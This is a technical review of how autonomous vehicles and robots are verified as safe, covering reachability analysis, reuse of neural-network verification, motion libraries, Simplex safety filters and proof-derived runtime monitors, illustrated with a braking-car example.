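In *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, Jang and Xiao (2026) explain the risk of using a single network to solve a whole family of safety problems. The network can overestimate or underestimate safety, so it may rate unsafe states as safe, without any warning, when obstacles are arranged in a rare way.

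*ORN-CBF* (2025) and Derajić remove part of this risk through the form of the function. The true value function never exceeds ℓ, so they write

V = ℓ − r, with r ≥ 0,

compute ℓ directly from the observed obstacles and let the network learn only r. Inside an observed obstacle, ℓ is negative and V is therefore negative too, however wrong the network is. For the braking car, ℓ is the gap and r is the braking distance. If the network returns 20 m instead of 28.6 m, it still rates a collision as unsafe, but it wrongly rates a gap of 25 m at 20 m/s as safe. Derajić accordingly calls the learned functions barrier "candidates".

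*ORN-CBF* assumes that the surroundings don't move, and it gets its training examples from a grid solver, which limits it to about six state variables. Derajić also covers moving obstacles and replaces the grid solver with a search over the extreme control actions, which lets the method handle up to 13 state variables.

Jang and Xiao design their model so that its remaining errors make it too cautious rather than too optimistic. They also cap ℓ, so that obstacles beyond a known distance cannot affect the result. If the cap is 10 m and the braking car's top speed is 20 m/s, V reaches the cap at a gap of 38.6 m, which makes that the known distance. The network therefore needs only a window around the robot as input. It can train on small scenes and then run in large ones, with a few milliseconds of preparation for each.

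*Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability* (Muenprasitivej and Aksaray, 2026) adds a statistical test during operation. A network predicts, for the current obstacles, the set of states from which the robot can return to a safe region. The program then tests smaller and larger versions of this set and keeps the largest that meets the required level of safety. In simulation, this runs fast enough for real-time planning. The test gives a probabilistic guarantee for the robot's current layout, which good average performance in training cannot provide.

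### Rechecking a neural network

When a network's inputs or weights change, a verifier can often keep most of its old case distinctions. Wei and Liu show this with the small network from the section on uncertainty. The function

f(x) = max(0, −2x) + max(0, x)

reproduces its bounds. For inputs from −5 to 3, interval arithmetic adds the largest values of the two terms, 10 and 3, although no input makes both large at once. The total of 13 exceeds the limit of 12, so the verifier needs the split at −1, which gives 2 to 10 on the left and 0 to 5 on the right.

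Now suppose the inputs may range from −6 to 3. The right branch has not changed, so its result still holds. The verifier only has to recheck the left branch, which now covers inputs from −6 to −1. Its outputs range from 2 to 12, which just passes.

With some preparation, the verifier can skip even this check. It could have verified the left branch for inputs from −6 to 0 at the start, which gives outputs from 0 to 12 and covers later changes that keep the inputs in that range. Or it can use the network's steepest slope, which is 2. Since the inputs have moved by at most 1, the outputs can move by at most 2, so the old bounds of 2 to 10 widen to 0 to 12.

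To allow for changes in the weights, Wei and Liu replace each weight by an interval and verify all the networks in that range together. If the weight −2 may lie anywhere between −2.1 and −1.9, the original left branch gives outputs from 1.9 to 10.5 and the right branch from 0 to 5.1. Both pass, so retraining that keeps the weight in this interval needs no new check. However, changes in inputs and weights can both push the output toward the limit of 12. If inputs could also go down to −6, the upper bound would be 12.6 and the check would fail.

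If only the last layer changes, the verifier can store the set of values that reach this layer and recompute just the final step.

Wei and Liu tested these methods on a network that predicts human motion, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer and an input set split into 250 branches. The table gives average times over 100 successive changes. Coverage is the share of randomly chosen inputs that lie in a verified branch.

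| What changes | Method | Time | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Full check | 11.23 s | 99.93% |
| Inputs | Reused branches and slope bound | 1.44 s | 100.0% |
| Inputs | The same, with enlarged input sets | 0.95 s | 97.01% |
| All weights | Full check | 11.55 s | 93.70% |
| All weights | Reused branches | 3.90 s | 93.67% |
| All weights | Reused branches and interval weights | 0.43 s | 93.14% |
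| Last layer | Full check | 11.40 s | 94.38% |
| Last layer | Reused branches, interval weights and stored values | 0.12 s | 93.67% |

With all the methods combined, checking a new last layer was 94 times faster and lost less than one percentage point of coverage. But in the tests with changing weights, even the full check left about 6 per cent of the inputs unverified, so a controller that needs a proof for every input would still not have one. The weights changed by only about 0.0005 per step, and the advantage shrinks when the inputs or weights change faster, because they leave the prepared margins sooner.

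These checks cover a single pass through the network, not the machine's motion. But they can quickly confirm that a retrained network's commands stay within the ranges that an older proof about the whole system relied on.

### Reusing the verifier's intermediate results

A complete verifier splits its problem into cases by fixing ReLU units as active or inactive, and finds that some combinations are impossible. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) store these combinations for later checks. The combinations remain impossible if the network is unchanged and the new check covers subsets of the old inputs and the old forbidden outputs.

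Such a narrower check is unnecessary if the old check proved the network safe, because that proof already covers it. The stored combinations help when the old check found a violation or ran out of time. For example, engineers may find that a network is unsafe for speeds from 19 to 20 m/s and then check 19 to 19.5 m/s. The method made series of such checks up to 1.9 times faster. It does not help after retraining, because the new network may allow combinations that the old one did not.

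Another approach stores a set of values halfway through the network, called a template, after proving that every value in it leads to an acceptable output. If the values in a later check fall inside the template, the verifier can stop there. This remains valid after a change in the earlier layers, because the proof concerns only the later ones. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, by Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), gives a formula for the speed-up, which in simplified form is

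S = 1/(1 + c − ρ(L − k)/L),

where L is the number of layers, k is the layer with the template, ρ is the share of checks that match it and c is the relative cost of making and searching templates. With seven layers, a template after the third, matches in 60 per cent of checks and a cost of 5 per cent, the verifier is 1.4 times as fast. Without any matches it is 5 per cent slower than if it had started from scratch each time.

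Das and colleagues tested templates in checks of whether changing a few pixels can alter an image classifier's result. Templates made verification up to 1.91 times faster for some networks and 1 to 14 per cent slower for others. They worked best on networks trained to be verifiable. In other networks, different checks often leave different ReLU units undecided, and a template wide enough to cover them all is usually too wide to verify. The researchers' program, FastCert, first runs 200 sample checks and uses templates only where it predicts a speedup. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as the earlier template method.

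### Choosing what to reuse

The methods differ in the changes they cover and in how much of the original guarantee they keep.

| Method | Suitable changes | Time for a new answer | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start on the whole grid | Obstacles, disturbances or dynamics, with few state variables | Seconds to hours | Exact or conservative once finished |
| Local grid updates | Changes that affect a small part of the grid | About 0.3 to 1.2 s | Usually conservative once finished |
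| Family of certificates | Parameters chosen in advance | One network evaluation | None until someone verifies the network |
| Obstacles as network input | New layouts of obstacles | Milliseconds in the fastest case | Partial or probabilistic |
| Rechecking a network | Small changes in inputs or weights | 0.1 to 3.9 s in the motion-prediction tests | Proof for the inputs covered, for one pass |

A family of certificates responds fastest to a gradual change that engineers can foresee, such as a heavier load, but someone still has to verify the family. A grid update gives a stronger result for an unexpected obstacle if the system has few enough state variables and the robot can wait.

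The solver can also start from a learned certificate, even one that is wrong in places, because a warm start gives a conservative result from any starting function. Herbert and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a drone could store value functions for several masses and start from a blend of the nearest two. Tonkens and colleagues' methods also accept a learned function as a starting point. The guarantee then comes from the solver, while the learned certificate affects how long the computation takes and how conservative the result is.

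## How do working systems divide verification between design time and run time?

Most practical designs do the slow calculations before deployment and store the results, so during operation the machine only has to make a quick comparison between them and its surroundings. The designs differ in what they store and what the machine checks.

| Design | Before deployment | During operation | The guarantee rests on |
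|---|---|---|---|
| Library of verified motions | Reachable sets of manoeuvres, or a bound on the tracking error | Choose motions that miss the obstacles | The vehicle model and disturbance bounds |
| Reachability-based trajectory design | One reachable set for a family of trajectories | Optimise over the trajectories that miss the obstacles | The bound on how far the vehicle strays from a trajectory |
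| Simplex or safety filter | A safe controller or safe set | Replace commands that would lead out of the safe states | The safe set and the prediction of each command's effect |
| Monitor derived from a proof | A proof about a model and a formula for the monitor | Compare commands and measurements with the model | The proof, while the measurements fit the model |

### Libraries of verified motions

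A manoeuvre's reachable set, measured from the point where the manoeuvre starts, is the same everywhere on a uniform surface. Engineers can therefore compute it once in advance, and the car only has to place it on the road ahead and check whether it overlaps any obstacles.

To join two manoeuvres, engineers must show that they verified the second from every state in which the first can end. Suppose the braking car's library has one manoeuvre that holds 20 m/s for half a second and another that brakes to a stop. The first starts at 19.8 to 20.2 m/s, stays in that range and ends at 19.9 to 20.1 m/s, so it can follow itself any number of times. Braking can also follow it, because the engineers verified braking from speeds up to 20.3 m/s. During operation, the computer adds the stored maximum distances, 10.1 m for holding speed and 29.4 m for braking, and accepts the pair if the gap is more than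 39.5 m.

In *Formal Verification of Maneuver Automata for Parameterized Motion Primitives*, Heß, Althoff and Sattel store the permitted connections between manoeuvres in a graph called a manoeuvre automaton. Their program begins with a guessed starting set for each manoeuvre and computes the states in which the manoeuvre can end. If those end states do not all fit inside the next manoeuvre's starting set, the program enlarges that set and repeats the calculation. The repetition may never end, in which case the engineers have to change the controller or the manoeuvres.

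In the numerical example, all the connections passed after one round. The library contains nine manoeuvres, which lead from a left turn, a right turn or straight driving to any of these three. Each covers infinitely many trajectories, because its speed and curvature can take any value in a range. An optimiser can adjust these values on the road without affecting the proof. The speeds range only from 16.5 to 16.9 m/s, so the car can swerve around an obstacle but cannot brake for one.

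In *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning*, Majumdar and Tedrake (2016) built a library of funnels, which are reachable sets around planned paths, for a small fixed-wing aeroplane. For each path, they designed a controller that keeps the funnel as narrow as possible under the worst allowed disturbance. Proving that the aeroplane stays inside the funnel requires showing that certain polynomials are never negative.

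Testing directly whether a polynomial is never negative is NP-hard, so the program tries to write each polynomial as a sum of squares. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y² and therefore cannot be negative. Some polynomials that are never negative cannot be written this way, so the program may miss a valid funnel.

Funnels also help the aeroplane choose between manoeuvres. The planned path of a steep roll may pass farther from the trees than straight flight, but gusts may push the aeroplane further off course during the roll, so the roll's funnel may touch a tree when the funnel for straight flight does not. Majumdar and Tedrake tested the method indoors at about 12 mph (5.4 m/s).

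A funnel library may not contain a route even where one exists. *PiP-X* (2022), a later paper on replanning among moving obstacles, also uses funnels and notes that a sparser library produces coarser plans.

FaSTrack avoids this problem by storing a bound on the tracking error instead of a set of paths. Herbert, Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2017, and Chen, Herbert and colleagues extended it in a longer paper in 2021. A fast planner uses a very simple model to move an imaginary point, and the real vehicle follows the point. Before deployment, engineers compute the farthest the vehicle can be from the point. During operation, the planner enlarges every obstacle by this distance.

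The offline computation is a Hamilton-Jacobi game in which the vehicle tries to stay close to the point, while the point and the wind try to get away from it. If r is the vehicle's state relative to the point and ℓ(r) is the squared distance between them, the value is

V(r) = sup over the point's motion and the disturbance, inf over u, of the largest ℓ during the run.

The lowest value of V gives the tracking error bound. Treating the planner as an opponent trying to escape, though it isn't one, makes the bound valid for every path it might choose. The vehicle needs the optimal controller from the game only when its tracking error approaches the bound.

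To find the bound in one dimension, suppose the point moves at up to p and can reverse instantly, while the vehicle can change its speed at a − D in the worst case. If the point reverses while the vehicle is moving at p, their relative speed is 2p, and the vehicle moves 2p²/(a − D) relative to the point before their speeds match. If the vehicle was half that distance behind, it ends up equally far away on the other side, so the bound is p²/(a − D). With a = 8 m/s² and D = 1 m/s², the bound is 0.57 m at 2 m/s but 57 m at 20 m/s, which makes a planning model that can reverse instantly useless for a fast car.

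For a simulated car with five state variables, the offline computation took about 23 hours. While driving, the car needed 66 ms for each planning step and 2 ms for each command. For a ten-variable quadrotor model, which splits into smaller systems, the computation took about 12 hours and gave a bound of 0.9 m. The planner therefore rejects every gap narrower than 1.8 m, even in still air. This is the usual disadvantage of a fixed margin, although FaSTrack calculates its margin rather than guessing it.

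### Reachability-based trajectory design

Reachability-based trajectory design (RTD) stores one reachable set for a family of trajectories. One or more numbers k, such as a speed and a turning rate, identify each trajectory. The stored set contains a pair (z, k) if a vehicle following trajectory k might pass through state z. When the sensors find an obstacle, the planner excludes every k that is paired in the set with a point in the obstacle, then chooses the best remaining k. Every trajectory ends in a fallback manoeuvre.

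For the braking car, k could be the speed it holds for half a second before braking. Ignoring the time needed to reach that speed, the car covers at most 0.5k + k²/14 metres. If the engineers add 1 m for tracking error and the obstacle is 30 m away, the planner may choose any speed up to 16.9 m/s. Without the extra metre, the limit would be 17.3 m/s.

*RTD-RAX* (Morales-Cuadrado, Chung and colleagues, 2026) explains that this allowance for tracking error has to cover the worst case, so the planner may reject safe trajectories. Engineers also usually estimate the error from sample runs, so the guarantee depends on how well the samples cover the vehicle's behaviour. The offline model cannot include disturbances that become known only during operation.

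RTD-RAX, published in March 2026, moves the final safety check to run time. The planner quickly finds a promising trajectory using a stored set that omits the allowance for tracking error. A second program then computes a reachable set for that trajectory from the robot's current state under the current disturbance.

To make this fast, the program tracks only a lower and an upper bound for each state variable. For the braking car, the lower bound on the gap shrinks at a rate given by the upper bound on the speed, and the upper bound on the speed falls at the weakest braking rate the disturbance allows. A system with n variables therefore needs 2n equations, which the program can solve in a few milliseconds.

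If the resulting boxes touch an obstacle, RTD-RAX reduces the planned speed. If that is not enough, it steers against the disturbance, and if that also fails, it enlarges the obstacles and plans again. If the robot finds no safe trajectory in time, it performs its fallback manoeuvre.

The researchers tested RTD-RAX in three simulations of a small wheeled robot. In the first, the robot had to pass through a narrow gap between two obstacles. Standard RTD rejected every trajectory, but RTD-RAX found a straight path through the gap and certified it as safe. In the second, both methods got around an angled obstacle, but RTD-RAX took shorter routes.

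The third test was a 6 m course with three gates, where a disturbance pushed the robot towards the nearest obstacle before each gate. Standard RTD collided with the first obstacle in its third planning cycle, while RTD-RAX reached the goal after 19 cycles. The collision is consistent with the offline proof, because the disturbance produced behaviour outside the offline model.

Average times per planning cycle over 20 trials of the third test were as follows.

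| Step | Standard RTD | RTD-RAX |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the constraints | 2.15 ms | 2.41 ms |
| Choosing a trajectory | 6.48 ms | 0.54 ms |
| Computing the reference path | 0.73 ms | 1.22 ms |
| Verifying it | none | 2.23 ms |
| Repairing it | none | 4.20 ms |
| Whole cycle | 9.39 ms | 10.63 ms |

Verification and repair together take 6.43 ms, but the total time rises by only 1.24 ms because choosing a trajectory became twelve times faster. Morales-Cuadrado and colleagues attribute the 1.24 ms difference to run-time certification and call it negligible. A planner without the faster trajectory selection would slow down more.

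The main weakness of the test is that RTD-RAX received a perfect measurement of the disturbance, including its limits along each planned trajectory. A real robot can usually detect a gust or a slippery patch only after entering it. If the robot underestimates the disturbance, the certificate can be wrong. Morales-Cuadrado and colleagues leave hardware tests to future work.

### Simplex and safety filters

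The Simplex architecture pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simple, verified backup controller. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car, in which the student may drive as long as the instructor can still prevent an accident. The hard part is deciding when to switch. A system that always used the backup would be safe but would gain nothing from the high-performance controller.

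Musau and colleagues applied the idea to a one-tenth-scale race car. Its computer predicts the set of positions the car could reach under the unverified controller's commands and switches to the backup if that set touches an obstacle. The method uses only a controller's commands, so the researchers used it with several path-following and machine-learning controllers. It assumes that opposing cars keep a constant speed and direction over a short horizon, so an opponent that swerves may leave the set predicted for it.

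A safety filter can correct a command without handing over control. One common type uses a control barrier function h, such as g − v²/14 for the braking car. At every instant, the filter chooses the command closest to the proposed one that keeps the rate of change of h at or above −γh under the worst disturbance. For a moving car, this means

u ≤ 7γh/v − 8.

At 20 m/s with γ = 1, the filter lets the car cruise until the gap falls to 51.4 m. At 40 m it requires braking of at least 4 m/s², and at 28.6 m it requires the full 8 m/s². A Simplex system could let the car cruise almost to 28.6 m and then brake fully. Engineers can also make the filter intervene later by choosing a larger γ. With γ = 10, it first intervenes at 30.9 m.

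*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) discusses the disadvantages of such filters. If the action enters the dynamics in a complicated way, the filter has to solve a difficult optimisation problem, with no reliable bound on how long that takes. Several constraints can conflict, leaving no permitted command. Near the edge of the safe set, the filter may switch on and off rapidly and wear out the actuators.

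Another option is to average the two controllers' commands and give the backup more weight as danger increases. This produces smoother motion but is hard to verify. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the averaged command may send the vehicle straight into it.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex layer for machines that use large language or vision models. They argue that a proof about such a model is useful in practice only if engineers connect it to the requirements of the whole machine.

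### Choosing the safe region by context

A Simplex system relies on a set of states from which the backup controller can recover. A single set valid for every road may be small, in which case the backup takes over more often than necessary. Jäger and colleagues' method, published in October 2026, computes separate sets for different bends and combines only the relevant ones at run time.

One delivery robot must stay within 1 m of its path. Before deployment, researchers divided the possible path curvatures into narrow ranges. For each range, a program split the robot's possible position and heading errors into cells. It kept a cell if every trajectory starting there stayed within the 1 m limit and, within 3.5 s, reached a small region where the backup controller is stable in every bend. This took about 100 minutes for each version of the controller.

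During operation, the robot estimates which curvatures it will meet while the backup recovers. It accepts a command only if the predicted state is in the safe sets for all of those curvatures. On a straight road, the robot can ignore the sets for sharp bends, which leaves the unverified controller more freedom.

The proof has a gap when the curvature changes during a recovery. Jäger and colleagues claim that a state in all the relevant sets is safe even then, but they computed each set for a curvature that stays in one range. A robot could start in the overlap of two sets and drift 0.9 m from the path while recovering in a left-hand bend. If a right-hand bend follows, the robot may no longer be in the safe set for that bend. To close the gap, the researchers would have to show that the robot stays in the overlap during the recovery, or compute reachable sets that include the change of curvature.

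No such failure occurred in 4,000 simulated runs, which used the same simplified model as the proof. The curvature changed along the path, and the researchers reversed the unverified controller's steering for 3 s in each run, but the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m from its path. The system decided whether to switch by predicting only one control step, or 0.05 s, ahead.

This short prediction failed both in a more realistic simulator with wheel slip and on the real robot. The table gives the largest distance from the path on circular courses across all tested configurations.

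| Prediction looks ahead | Realistic simulator | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

Jäger and colleagues used two backup controllers, a slower one with a larger safe set and a faster one. In the simplified model, switching between them let the unverified controller stray farther before the backup had to take over. On the real robot, this switching caused the three violations that occurred with a 0.5 s prediction, while either controller alone kept the robot within 0.94 m.

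Looking 0.75 s ahead kept the robot within the limit in all these tests, but the researchers found this value by trial, so safety on the real robot depends on tests as well as on the proof. The researchers suggest replacing this tuning by including wheel slip and actuator delays in the offline model.

They also used the system to supervise a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. With a 0.6 s prediction, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path in three runs on an urban course, excluding the start and end. The backup took over once per run on average, for about a second at most. In all the circular tests with the real robot, each decision took an average of 0.028 ms and a maximum of 4.13 ms, with 50 ms available.

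### Monitors derived from a proof

A machine can also check during operation whether it still behaves like the model used in its safety proof. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, derive such checks with a method called ModelPlex. The offline proof shows that every run of a model α, repeated any number of times, is safe. The monitor then tests whether at least one run of α leads from one measurement, x, to the next, x⁺. A theorem prover turns this test into ordinary arithmetic that the machine can evaluate quickly.

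Suppose the braking car travels at 20 m/s and brakes at a commanded 6 m/s². With a disturbance of at most 1 m/s², its speed after 0.1 s must be between 19.3 and 19.5 m/s. If the measured speed is 19.6 m/s, the model's assumptions have been violated, perhaps because there is ice on the road. The monitor can detect this while the obstacle is still far away.

ModelPlex can also check commands before they reach the brakes or the engine. If a command breaks the rules used in the proof, the system discards it and applies the fallback, and the proof still holds. Deviations of the physical world from the model are harder to handle, because sensors detect them only after they have happened. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the fallback would keep the modeled car safe if it acted from the last state that passed the check, but the real car has already left that state.

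Sensor errors make the monitor less sensitive. If each speed measurement may be wrong by 0.1 m/s, the monitor must accept any measured drop between 0.3 and 0.9 m/s. If ice reduces braking to 4 m/s², the true drop is 0.4 m/s, which the monitor may accept. Over half a second, the model predicts a measured drop of at least 2.3 m/s, but the measured drop on ice would be at most 2.2 m/s, so the monitor can detect the problem by comparing measurements taken half a second apart.

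VeriPhy, a related set of tools, translates the monitor and the fallback into machine code and proves that the translation is correct. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* applies both methods to a simulated car. The safety proof took 279 manual steps, and a computer can recheck it in 23 s. The researchers used the same monitor with four automatic controllers and a human driver on three courses. The table shows how often measurements did not fit the model.

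| Course | Rough steering controller | Smoother controllers | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | 36.8% | 8.2 to 14% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns | 18.6% | 4.0 to 11% | 21.1% |
| Fast curves | did not finish | 66% | 48% |

The controllers' commands broke the proof's rules much less often, in at most 4.7 per cent of cases, and the researchers report no safety violations. They conclude that the formal guarantee applies most of the time, but it did not on the fast course, where the three smoother controllers failed the model check about two thirds of the time. When the check failed, the car relied on braking without the full guarantee.

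### Can engineers replace a learned controller without a new proof?

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, draft, September 2026) sets out conditions under which engineers can retrain or replace the controller behind a run-time check without a new proof.

They first describe a common mistake. Suppose a statistical check wrongly approves an unsafe action 5 per cent of the time. If the controller may keep proposing actions until one passes, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k unsafe proposals passes is

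1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ.

This is 40 per cent for ten proposals and 92 per cent for fifty. A new controller that proposes more alternatives can therefore make the machine less safe even if the check stays the same.

Wan and colleagues avoid this problem with three conditions:

1. The check computes a set of permitted actions and has a known limit on the probability that this set contains any unsafe action.
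2. The controller can act only through the check, and nothing it reports can loosen the check.
3. An offline proof shows that the machine stays safe after any sequence of safe permitted actions and correct uses of the fallback, except with a small probability η, whichever controller proposed the actions.

For the braking car, the check could compute the highest acceleration that is safe for every gap and speed consistent with the measurements. It would then reject every proposal above that limit, however many the controller made. The second condition would fail if the check accepted riskier actions whenever a neural network reported high confidence.

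If αₜ is the limit on the probability of an unsafe set at step t, the probability of a violation over T steps is at most

α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η.

This bound follows from the stated assumptions. A violation requires either an unsafe action in the permitted set at some step or a failure of the offline proof, and the probability of at least one of these is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. But the third condition assumes a large part of the result. If engineers estimate η from test drives with the old controller, the new controller may lead the car into situations those drives never covered.

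The limits αₜ are also hard to obtain. They must hold after every possible history, even for a controller that knows the true state and the past sensor errors. Such a controller could turn left whenever the car's position estimate was wrong and right whenever it was correct. A left turn would then mean that the estimate was wrong, so the limit could not be small if the error persisted. Even if engineers achieved a limit of one in a million per check, the limits would add up to a bound of 7.2 per cent after an hour at 20 checks a second.

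Wan and colleagues give a second version that avoids both problems. It uses a single probability Γ that the true state leaves the estimated range at any point in the run. If the check always permits only actions that are safe for every state in that range, the probability of a violation is at most Γ + η. Γ must hold for every controller, so a conformal bound calibrated on runs with one controller is not enough.

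Even a perfect check cannot make up for missing information. Suppose the car is 70 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s and wants to hold its speed for another half second. This is safe on the dry road from the earlier example, where the car needs 28.6 m to stop, but not on the wet one, where it needs 66.7 m and would have only 60 m left. Let α be the probability that the check permits this on the wet road and β the probability that it refuses on the dry road. If δ measures how well the sensors can distinguish the two roads, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly, then

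α + β + δ ≥ 1.

With δ = 0, a check that permits the action at most 1 per cent of the time on the wet road can permit it at most 1 per cent of the time on the dry road. With δ = 0.3, it can permit the action up to 31 per cent of the time on the dry road. The car can still be safe by braking at once, which works on both roads.

Engineers who replace a controller may be able to keep the proof, but they still have to test whether the machine stays within the model. In the waypoint-following tests on the rectangular course, the same monitor flagged the car as not fitting the model 8 per cent of the time with one controller and 37 per cent with another. The theorem still held, but its assumptions failed more than four times as often. Wan and colleagues' conclusion that a new controller affects only performance, such as how often the fallback takes over, leaves this out. Jäger and colleagues' look-ahead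 time raises a similar problem, because they chose it in tests with reversed steering, and a new network could make other kinds of mistakes.
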